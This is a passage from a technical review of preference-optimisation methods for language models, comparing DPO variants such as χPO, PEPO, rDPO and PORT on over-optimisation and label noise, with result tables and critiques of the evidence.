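Huang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR with three random seeds. GPT-4o compared the final policies' summaries of 512 posts with the summaries in the dataset. The table gives the win rates with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
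| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At β = 0.05, χPO lost 8.5 points between one and four epochs, about half as much as DPO. At β = 0.005, χPO did not decline, while DPO collapsed almost completely. A separate plot of two-epoch runs shows that DPO peaked at about half an epoch and then deteriorated, while χPO improved and then levelled off at a much lower KL divergence.

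These results are strong evidence that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β, but weaker evidence that it produces a better policy than DPO. The best χPO result is only 0.7 points above the best DPO result, well within the error. χPO also regularises more than DPO at the same β, because it adds a second penalty of the same nominal strength. A DPO run with a larger β might therefore have been a fairer comparison for the later epochs.

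The three χPO results at β = 0.05 each use different settings of α and γ, so they do not show how a single training recipe declines. DPO had no corresponding extra parameters to tune. The three χPO results at β = 0.005 share the same settings, so the row-by-row comparison there is the cleaner test of longer training.

### DPO with a supervised loss

Adding a supervised loss to DPO can also be a form of pessimism. Liu, Lu and colleagues derived this combination in 2024 by optimising a policy against the least favourable reward function that still fits the preference data. The objective is the policy's reward relative to that of answers from a baseline policy, minus a KL penalty. This leads to a policy that does reasonably well whichever plausible reward function is correct.

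Solving the problem in that form is difficult for a language model. If the possible reward functions form a convex set, so that any average of two of them is also in the set, the mathematics allows the reward to be chosen first and the policy second. DPO's closed-form solution then handles the choice of policy. According to Huang and colleagues' account of the derivation, the result is

DPO loss − αβ · average of log π(y|x) over baseline answers

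where α sets the degree of pessimism. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's answers.

Pessimism about the reward leads to imitation of the reference model when that model is the baseline. For a given reward function, the most that any policy can gain over the reference model, after the KL penalty, is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r), where π_r is the best policy for that reward. The least favourable plausible reward is therefore the one whose best policy is closest to the reference model in forward KL. Minimising this forward KL is the same as maximising the average log-probability that π_r assigns to the reference model's answers.

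Huang and colleagues show that the argument can fail when the set is not convex. Their example has four possible answers and only two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of answers B and C. If the dataset contains ten pairs sampled from the reference model, there is about a 12% chance that it includes neither B nor C. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well. The supervised loss can't separate them either, because the reference model gives B and C the same probability. Training may therefore settle on the wrong one. The table gives the best policies at β = 0.1.

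| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, with or without the supervised loss | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| χPO | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| DPO for the average of the two rewards | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

χPO starts from the same wrong reward function but limits the damage. The example also reproduces the fall in preferred answers: DPO lowers the probability of A, the better of the two answers in the data, from 0.50 to 0.06, while χPO raises it.

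The last row adds the average of the two reward functions, which a convex set would include. This average would fit the data just as well, and the supervised loss would favour its policy by about 2.6 nats. That policy hedges between B and C and earns an average reward of 0.50. A large neural network doesn't represent a convex set of reward functions, but it can represent more than two, and may be able to hedge in this way. The example therefore proves that the guarantee doesn't extend to all policy classes, but it doesn't justify Huang and colleagues' broader statement that the method is insufficient to mitigate over-optimisation.

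The experimental evidence is nevertheless unfavourable to adding a supervised loss to DPO. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs at β = 0.01, DPO with a supervised loss peaked early and then declined, much like plain DPO. After one epoch on Anthropic's dialogue data at β = 0.05, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the supervised loss to the dataset's preferred answers 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. The result may depend on the weight of the supervised loss, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

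### Ensembles of reward models

A more direct way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. In classical RLHF, a developer can use the lowest of the models' scores for each answer, which penalises answers more when uncertainty is higher. Suppose three models make independent, normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, as they might on familiar answers, taking the minimum lowers the score by about 0.08 on average. If the standard deviation is 1, it lowers the score by about 0.85.

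Coste, Anwar and colleagues used this worst-case approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Barla and colleagues cite those experiments as evidence that the approach reduces over-optimisation. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If each of three models has an independent 10% chance of overrating an unfamiliar answer, all three will overrate it only 0.1% of the time. If a shared flaw causes the mistakes, all three will overrate it 10% of the time, and taking the minimum will not help. For example, a tendency to reward length could come from the preference labels and appear in every model.

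In reward-model distillation, which Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues proposed in 2024, the policy learns to match the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives two answers, instead of learning only which answer was preferred. If the reward model scores one answer 2 points above the other and β = 0.1, the target margin is 20 nats. This target is finite even if every label for the pair favours the same answer, so distillation restores the accidental protection that Azar and colleagues attributed to reward models in RLHF.

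Using an ensemble of reward models also makes distillation pessimistic. Barla and colleagues report that Fisch and colleagues also found ensembles helpful against over-optimisation. The method is less simple than DPO because developers must train reward models before the policy. As in IPO, a finite target for each scored pair also leaves the probabilities of unscored answers undetermined.

### Importance-weighted DPO

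Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach, based on their argument that DPO's pull towards the reference model works only locally. Their method keeps the fixed dataset but weights each pair by how likely the current policy would be to produce its two answers, relative to the reference model:

w = u_w · u_l

Multiplying the DPO loss by w, a technique called importance sampling, makes its average over the reference model's answers equal to the average of the unweighted loss over the current policy's answers. If the two models can produce the same answers, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss, and its squared term again gives the gradient of the KL penalty.

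Training must treat w as a constant when computing the gradient, as the derivation does for the squared term. Otherwise the policy could reduce the weighted loss simply by making both answers unlikely. With w held constant, a fall in both log-probabilities instead reduces the pair's influence on training. If the log-probabilities of the two answers change by +2 and −3 nats, the weight is e^(−1), or 0.37. If they change by −5 and −10 nats, the weight is e^(−15), and the pair has almost no effect on training.

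Weights can also become extremely large, because each is a product of ratios over every token in both answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe limiting them to a maximum of ε, but their printed formula, max(u_w u_l, ε), would set a minimum instead. Large weights would stay unlimited, and no pair would drop out of training. The formula that matches their description is min(u_w u_l, ε). In their comparison of limits, log ε = 1, a maximum weight of about 2.7, gave the highest win rate, about 92%.

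The main test was the two-epoch TL;DR experiment with Llama 3.2, in which plain DPO at β = 0.01 peaked early. The gold reward model had 8 billion parameters and agreed with held-out human preferences 75.2% of the time. χPO was the only existing method that avoided the decline. Importance-weighted DPO also avoided it and had a higher average win rate than any existing method.

Its policy settled at a distance d of about 5.5 from the reference model, or a KL divergence of about 30 nats. With stronger regularisation, at β = 0.1, the policy drifted further than those of the other methods and still performed better, so the method is not just a more cautious version of DPO at every setting.

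The method mainly reduces the influence of pairs that no longer resemble what the policy writes. This slows training, which Nguyen and colleagues see as an advantage because further updates on such pairs could make the policy worse. The method is pessimistic only in a loose sense, because it doesn't estimate uncertainty or lower the reward of unfamiliar answers. It also can't provide information about an answer that appears in no pair.

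### PEPO: agreement between policies

Pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), from Barla and colleagues, applies the worst-case idea to policies instead of reward models. It has three steps:

1. Divide the preference pairs into L separate subsets.
2. Train one policy on each subset with a slightly modified DPO loss, −log σ(βh + λ). The positive number λ reduces the margin needed to explain each preference.
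3. When answering a prompt, give each possible answer the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescale these probabilities to add up to one.

The full method also adjusts each policy's probabilities before taking the minimum, so that the policies' implicit rewards share a common baseline. The following example, with three policies and three answers, omits that adjustment.

| | A | B | C |
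|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Policy 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Policy 3 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Only the first policy favours B, so the combination rarely gives it. The answer on which all three agree gains probability.

Rejection sampling avoids having to compute the rescaled probabilities for every possible text, which would be impossible. One policy generates a complete answer, and the sampler accepts it with a probability equal to the answer's minimum probability divided by the probability that policy gives it. If the sampler rejects the answer, the policy generates another. In the example, the minimum probabilities add up to 0.65, so the sampler needs about 1.5 attempts on average. If they added up to 0.001, it would need about 1,000.

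Barla and colleagues found that this procedure could reject answers very often. For their large experiments, they used an approximation that needs less compute and combines the policies' probabilities one token at a time. In a comparison on Llama, rejection sampling had the highest win rate, plain DPO generated answers fastest, and the token-level version offered the best compromise between win rate and speed. The policies share one frozen model and differ only in their low-rank adapters, so memory use grows little. If the policies train in parallel, training is also faster than DPO because each policy trains on only part of the data. Because the result is not a single set of weights, developers can't easily use it as the starting point for another stage of training.

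PEPO has a single-policy guarantee that does not require knowing which distribution produced the answers. The proof covers the tabular setting, in which a separate number represents each answer to each prompt and nothing learned about one answer carries over to another. The error bound grows with the number of possible prompts and the square of the number of possible answers. For language, both the bound and the required ensemble are far too large to be practical. With 100,000 prompts, 10¹⁴¹ possible summaries and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 2,300 policies, while the experiments used two or three.

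The gap appears even in a small test with 20 possible answers. The formula gives 32 policies at the same failure rate, but Barla and colleagues obtained the best results with three. Larger ensembles learned more slowly because each policy had less data. The theorem also applies to the exact minimum of the policies' probabilities, whereas the rejection sampler in the Llama comparison used their average minus 0.1 times their standard deviation. The proof for this version requires a multiplier of √(L − 1), where L is the number of policies, or about 1.4 for three policies.

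In the language-model experiments, PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off when the ensemble was large enough, while DPO's fell. Two policies were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. These experiments directly test for the decline over time, but they do not isolate pessimism as the reason PEPO avoided it. With equal batch sizes, each of three policies makes only a third as many updates per epoch as plain DPO, so after six epochs each has made as many updates as DPO makes in two. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of updates, or averaging the same policies instead of taking their minimum, would show how much the worst-case rule contributes.

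### When the data come from another model

The guarantees for direct methods make different assumptions about where the answers came from.

| Method | What the theory guarantees | Source of the answers | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Single-policy coverage | The reference model | Bounded implicit rewards for every possible policy |
| DPO with supervised loss | Single-policy coverage | A distribution that covers a known baseline well | Convex set of reward functions |
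| Importance-weighted DPO | Unbiased estimate of the online loss | The reference model | No limit on the weights |
| PEPO | Single-policy coverage | Any fixed distribution, which may be unknown | Tabular setting and exact sampling |

The condition on the source often fails in practice. For example, some UltraFeedback answers come from GPT-4, and outside developers can't compute its probabilities. The TL;DR comparisons appeared in 2020, before the Pythia models existed, so Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet the assumption of their theorem. Fine-tuning Pythia on human summaries brings it closer to the data but doesn't make it the source.

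Barla and colleagues show how badly χPO can be affected when the reference model does not match the data. In their example with three possible answers, the best answer made up 93% of the data, but the reference model gave it a probability of only 0.00025. χPO treated this answer as highly uncertain, despite the plentiful data on it, and favoured a worse one. With β = 0.001 and an estimated advantage of 0.5 for the best answer, χPO's formula would give that answer a probability of only about 12%. PEPO found the best answer because its separate policies agreed. When the reference model matched the data, both methods outperformed DPO.

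The example is deliberately extreme, and a method can still work when one of its assumptions fails. χPO remained stable on TL;DR despite the mismatch. That stability is evidence about the training procedure, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

### Which comparisons test the decline?

On UltraFeedback, Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss. They measured each trained model's win rate against the same model before preference training.

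| Model | PEPO, token-level | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the comparison shows which method reached the highest measured quality, but not whether that quality later fell. The results also can't show whether the data mismatch caused χPO's lower scores, as Barla and colleagues suggest, because PEPO differs from χPO in several other ways.

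Nguyen and colleagues' results beyond summarisation are similarly limited because each policy trained for one epoch. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO won 6.9% of comparisons, importance-weighted DPO 6.3% and plain DPO 5.8%. With 805 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred χPO's answers 67.2% of the time, about 4 points below the rate for plain DPO. So a method can be robust to long training on one task and still do worse than DPO after a normal run on another.

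In all three papers, the researchers proposing a method also ran the baselines. They had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines, so small advantages are hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that χPO avoided the decline at β = 0.01, with a larger model and a different judge, is more convincing because they were promoting a competing method. The evidence that importance-weighted DPO and PEPO are stable still comes only from the groups that introduced them.

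## Are objectives built for noisy labels also robust to long training?

Pessimistic methods discount answers supported by little data, but they do not specifically address labels that record the wrong winner. Several other methods do, and researchers call them "robust", which can mean two things. A method is robust to label noise if wrong labels do little harm after a given amount of training, and robust to over-optimisation if further training does little harm, however good the labels are.

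Robustness to noisy labels doesn't imply robustness to long training. In Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs, the same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline they saw in DPO. Removing every labelling error might therefore leave much of the decline, although wrong labels can still make it worse.

### How wrong labels gain influence

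*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differing expertise, and careless or hostile feedback as sources of label noise. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. A label that goes against the majority is not always an error, because people honestly disagree. When each pair has a single label, nobody can tell a minority opinion from a mistake, and DPO pushes the margin towards infinity in either case.

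Wrong labels also gain influence as training continues. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the policy favours the better answer in every pair by the same amount, z = βh. The gradient weight of a correctly labelled pair is proportional to σ(−z), so it shrinks as z grows. Wrongly labelled pairs have weight proportional to σ(z), which grows, and their gradients push the policy towards the worse answer.

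| z | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the total weight from wrong labels | 10% | 23% | 50% | 69% |

The opposing pushes from the correctly labelled and mislabelled pairs balance at z = 2.2, which is a margin of 22 nats when β = 0.1. A policy that had to treat all the pairs alike would stop there. A large network can lower its loss further by memorising which pairs are mislabelled, and the margins on the correctly labelled pairs then start growing again.

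*wDPO* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with DPO on noisy preferences. Late in training, fewer than 30% of the pairs in a batch accounted for more than half of the gradient energy, a measure of how strongly each pair influences the model's update. The margin and the accuracy on held-out pairs stagnated or got worse. Neither metric measures the quality of the policy's own answers, so the experiment is better evidence for the memorisation account than for a link to over-optimisation.

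### Label smoothing

The simplest correction treats every label as having a probability ε of being wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who introduced DPO, proposed it in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). The loss is a weighted average of the DPO losses for the two possible labels:

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh)

This is the average loss for a pair on which a share 1 − ε of people agree, so the best margin is finite even if the pair has only one label:

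h = log((1 − ε)/ε) / β

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9 / 0.1, or about 22 nats. Above that, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the margin. Label smoothing therefore gives some protection against over-optimisation, although it is meant to handle wrong labels.

cDPO's target gives limited protection because it can be large. At the same β, IPO's target is only 5 or 10 nats, depending on how a paper scales the loss, and lowering β to 0.01 raises cDPO's target to 220 nats. Like the other pairwise losses, cDPO also constrains only the margin.

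### The unbiased correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that label smoothing gives the wrong margin even with unlimited data. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A and that errors flip 10% of the labels at random, so 74% of the labels favour A. At β = 0.1, the correct margin is 13.9 nats. Plain DPO on the noisy labels would settle at 10.5 nats and cDPO at 8.1, because smoothing pulls an already weakened preference further towards 50%.

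Their own loss, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) + ε log σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, so in the example it recovers the margin of 13.9 nats. The picture changes when a pair has only one label. Differentiating the loss and using σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z) gives the gradient weight, divided by β:

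[(1 − ε)σ(−z) + εσ(z)] / (1 − 2ε)

= σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

This agrees with the paper's formula. The first term is DPO's weight, which shrinks as the margin grows, and the second is a constant. Opposite labels on the same pair would cancel the constant, but a pair labelled only once has no opposite label. The weights for ε = 0.1 are as follows.

| Loss | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2.2 | z = 3 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
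| DPO | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| rDPO | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Under rDPO, the margin on an isolated pair therefore keeps growing at a steady rate, and the loss has no lower bound. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the larger weights speed up learning from both correct and wrong labels, which they consider an advantage because most labels are correct. That is reasonable for a short run, but in a long one the constant that enlarges the weights also removes the slight restraint DPO placed on the margin's growth.

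The correction also gets noisier as margins grow. The variance that label flips add to the loss of one pair is ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)². Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the network's outputs are bounded, which bounds this variance, but margins can become very large in long DPO runs. Their theory also implies that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

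Chowdhury and colleagues checked their policies during training, which is unusual in this literature. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews with positive sentiment, using 10,000 preference pairs and flipping 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier supplied both the original labels and the evaluation scores. The table gives the average score at three points in a run of 1,000 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data.

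| Steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched training on clean labels throughout, which is strong evidence of robustness to random flips. It is weak evidence about over-optimisation, because DPO with clean labels didn't decline either. A classifier that scores only sentiment would also miss a loss of fluency or variety. The pairs were not isolated, since a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large model wrote four reviews for each opening and the researchers compared these in up to six pairs, so some of the errors could cancel.

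cDPO was stable but ended below plain DPO. Its target explains this if ε was set to the true rate of 40%. Averaged over the flips, cDPO then aims for a predicted preference of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, which is hardly a preference at all. A policy that barely moves is stable for an uninteresting reason. On Anthropic's dialogue data with ε = 0.1, the order was the same. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, rDPO improved on the supervised model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

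### Training against the worst case

Both corrections need an estimate of the error rate. Distributionally robust optimisation avoids this by minimising the loss under the worst-case distribution within some distance of the observed data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to preference pairs. Its method, Dr. DPO, adds a parameter β′ that controls how much training relies on each pair.

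Optimising for the literal worst case would be a poor choice here. An adversary that reweights the pairs under a KL penalty gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/β′), so the pairs with the highest loss count most. Late in training, many of these are wrongly labelled. Zhu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as reducing the influence of corrupted pairs, which requires weights that fall as the loss rises.

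If an objective weights each pair by exp(−loss), correctly and wrongly labelled pairs both have an influence of σ(z)σ(−z). When 10% of the labels are wrong, they therefore account for 10% of the influence at every margin. This prevents the wrong labels from ever outweighing the correct ones, but it also means that the push towards larger margins never stops over a long run, even if every pair has many labels. Without the weighting, the wrong labels would crudely limit how large the margins grow.

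DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, limits the worst case to the preference probabilities. It takes the prompts and answers as given. For each pair it needs an estimate q of the share of people who prefer the first answer, and it lets the adversary move this share by up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution. The adversary always moves it against the policy's current view. The losses for the two possible labels differ by exactly β|h|, so the worst case amounts to the DPO loss plus a penalty:

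√(ρq(1 − q)) · β|h|

The move is capped so that the share stays between 0 and 1. The penalty discourages confident predictions, most strongly when opinion is evenly divided. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the best margins in nats are as follows.

| Share preferring A | 55% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 13.9 | 46.0 | infinite |
| DPO-PRO | 0 | 7.2 | 31.4 | infinite |

The last column matters most for long training. With one label per pair, the recorded share is 0% or 100%, so the penalty is zero and DPO-PRO is the same as DPO. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest smoothing the label first. Replacing 100% with 90% gives a best margin of 14 nats, compared with 22 for cDPO, so smoothing provides most of the restraint on a pair with one label.

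The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a model with over 3 billion parameters, after one epoch of preference training. The reward model Eurus 7B supplied the true preference probabilities, and they mixed each one with the probability of the opposite preference to simulate flipping 30% or 60% of the labels. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred answers.

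| Method | Eurus, no flips | Eurus, 30% | Eurus, 60% | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | GPT-4o-mini, 30% | GPT-4o-mini, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% | 44.9% | 38.8% | 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

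Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but in their own results both DPO and Dr. DPO did better at 30% noise. DPO-PRO was ahead under both judges only at 60%, where learning less from the data is an advantage because the labels favour the worse answer on average. At that rate, an answer that 90% of people prefer is labelled as the better one only 42% of the time.

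In a second task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls. DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons after training on clean labels and 63.9% after training with 30% of the labels flipped. Robustness doesn't explain why a method would do so much better with worse labels, so this result probably reflects a noisy evaluation.

With more information about each pair, an objective could set a finite margin without assuming an error rate. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a squared penalty that pulls βh towards the difference between two numerical ratings. If one answer is rated 1 point higher and the penalty's variance is set to 1, the best margin at β = 0.1 is about 12 nats, even with a single label. They too call their algorithms robust, meaning tolerant of inaccurate ratings.

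### Treating suspicious pairs separately

cDPO applies the same error rate to every pair. Liu and colleagues argue that reversed labels and near-ties need different treatment, and their winsorized DPO (wDPO) has a step for each. Winsorizing is a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in to a threshold instead of discarding them.

The first step starts after 30% of the training run. For pairs in each batch where the policy's preference strongly conflicts with the label, it mixes in the loss for the opposite label with a weight w. The gradient weight becomes σ(−z) − w, which is the cDPO expression with w in place of ε. A fixed cap limits the average w in a batch, so most pairs have w = 0. The second step sets a threshold at a chosen quantile of the batch's losses and moves losses above it part of the way down towards it.

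This makes better use of the correction than smoothing every label, provided that the policy is usually right when it disagrees with a label. But pairs on which the policy and label agree are still trained with plain DPO, which sets no finite target for the margin. The method also uses the policy's own margins to decide which labels are likely wrong. If over-optimisation has already distorted those margins, correct labels that would counteract it may look like errors.

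Liu and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, both with its natural noise and with added label flips. They report consistent gains over DPO and its variants, with the largest gains when they added flips. A later version of the paper, retitled *CompassDPO* (2026), presents the approach as a way to control training dynamics, guided by the implicit reward margin.

### Reweighting tokens

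A rejected answer can contain many correct sentences, and a preferred one can contain mistakes. PORT therefore assigns weights to tokens instead of whole pairs. It lines up the two answers position by position, ranks the probability of every token within the batch, and gives a position less weight if the rejected answer's token ranks well above the preferred answer's. The weight is

γ · exp(−ρ(F_l − F_w))

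where F_l and F_w are the two ranks, from 0 to 1, and γ and ρ are settings (this ρ is unrelated to the one in DPO-PRO). The caption to the paper's overview diagram gives the exponent the opposite sign, which would favour the suspicious tokens. The formula above matches the stated purpose.

Zhu and colleagues derive the ideal weights from each token's error rate and gradient size. Both are hard to obtain, so they use the ranks as a substitute. Across 8,752 tokens, the ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity they replace, so they account for about a fifth of its variation.

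PORT's settings complicate the comparison with DPO. With γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, every weight lies between 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT never gives a token less weight than DPO does. The weights multiply the log-ratios, which has much the same effect as raising β from 0.1 to about 0.15. All the DPO-based baselines used β = 0.1, so some of PORT's advantage could come from this difference. The researchers also chose the settings by the size of the margin on held-out pairs, which is a poor guide to the quality of a policy's answers. By that measure, the best γ was the largest they tried.

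The main experiment used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Zhu and colleagues reran the older methods under the same conditions with three random seeds. A reward model gave gold scores, shifted so that the starting model scored zero, and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, gold score | Llama 2 7B, win rate | Qwen3 4B, gold score | Qwen3 4B, win rate |
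|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.66 | 56.8% | 2.18 | 46.3% |
| cDPO | 3.18 | 60.5% | 2.38 | 46.9% |
| rDPO | 3.30 | 62.1% | 2.60 | 50.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 3.39 | 61.6% | 2.69 | 52.5% |
| PORT | 3.82 | 67.6% | 2.98 | 53.6% |

Every correction helped, including cDPO, which had done worse than plain DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments. With Qwen3, however, the two judges disagree on whether DPO itself helped. The gold score shows a clear improvement, but GPT-4 preferred the model as it was before training. Zhu and colleagues list wDPO as a baseline but give no results for it.

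In a second kind of noise, tested on Anthropic's harmlessness data, labels are more likely to be wrong when the two answers are close in quality. For example, a reward difference of 3 normally gives the correct label 95% of the time, but halving the labeller's sensitivity lowers this to 82%. With 40% of labels flipped at random, 38% of DPO's answers were safe, compared with 43% for cDPO, 44% for rDPO and 53% for PORT. Under the second kind of noise, the figures were 38% for DPO, 40% for both cDPO and rDPO, and 49% for PORT. It is plausible that cDPO and rDPO do worse under this noise, since they assume the same error rate for every pair, but each figure is based on 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points.

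The safety measure can also miss a collapse in quality. When a prompt asked how to push a sister into a river, PORT's answer was a long, irrelevant account of a Mother's Day weekend, which the classifier counted as harmless.

### Did anyone vary the length of training?

Most of these papers test only robustness to label flips, after a fixed amount of training. Kim and colleagues stopped after one epoch, and Zhu and colleagues compared finished models. This gap is notable in the PORT paper, because its theory makes a prediction about timing. For random flips, the proof that reweighting reduces gradient bias applies only once the average of σ(−βh) has fallen below the error rate. With 10% flips and β = 0.1, this happens at margins of about 22 nats, where wrong labels begin to outweigh correct ones. Zhu and colleagues did track training losses, but only for 30 steps on 128 pairs with a half-billion-parameter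 model.

Liu and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs in their diagnostic experiment but wDPO for only one. The wDPO run ended before the stage when gradients became concentrated, so the comparison can't show whether wDPO would have avoided this. The IMDb experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues remains the clearest test of quality over time, but it covers fewer than two epochs.

KL divergence received even less attention. Wu and colleagues plotted reward against it for DPO on IMDb reviews, but the noise was low-quality text in the supervised stage, and the preference data was unchanged. The model trained on better supervised data earned higher rewards at first, but the two models' rewards converged beyond a KL divergence of about 10. They attribute DPO's resistance to this kind of noise largely to β, the setting that also most affects over-optimisation.

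The flip experiments also leave out biased labellers. The closest work is *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), which studies cases where the rewards behind the training labels differ from those used for evaluation. Standard DPO got worse under such a shift, and the paper's two worst-case variants held up better. The guarantee is weak because the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

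A consistent labelling bias, such as a preference for longer answers, may matter more for over-optimisation than random errors do. Random flips favour short answers as often as long ones, so their effects on what the model learns about length largely cancel out. A labeller who consistently prefers longer answers pushes the model towards length on every pair. Label smoothing limits how far each pair can push the model, but it does not correct the bias.

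## Do fresh samples or a moving reference model prevent the decline?

Noise-robust losses change how much a policy learns from each label, but they still use a fixed set of answers and a fixed reference model. Online training replaces the fixed answers with new ones that the policy generates as it trains. Trust-region methods keep the fixed answers but update the reference model during training.

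### Online DPO and online IPO

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss and changes where the pairs come from. In the version that Calandriello and colleagues describe, each training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two new answers to each prompt in the batch.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on human comparisons, estimates the probability p that people would prefer one answer to the other.
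3. The algorithm computes the DPO loss for both possible labels and averages them with weights p and 1 − p.
4. It updates the policy, treating the sampled answers as fixed text.

Online IPO does the same with the squared loss. Neither method needs new human labels during training, because the preference model provides the labels.

Using p instead of a single label also gives DPO a finite target for the margin, as label smoothing does.

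Fresh samples also change IPO's objective. Offline IPO trains a policy to give answers that people prefer to those in the dataset, while online IPO compares the policy's answers with each other. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the optimum of online IPO is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that is the best response to its own answers once the KL penalty is included. Such a policy exists even when preferences are cyclic. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A equally strongly, and the reference model gives each answer a third of the time, the equilibrium policy does too. The equilibrium result does not hold for online DPO in general, but under the Bradley–Terry model the optimal RLHF policy is one of online DPO's stationary points.

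Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on summaries of news articles, using a policy with 770 million parameters and a preference model trained on the TL;DR comparisons. With PaLM 2 as judge, online IPO beat online DPO in 61% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 4 points across seeds. They chose the best settings and checkpoint for each method, so the result doesn't show how either would perform in a longer run.

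### The gap between online and offline training

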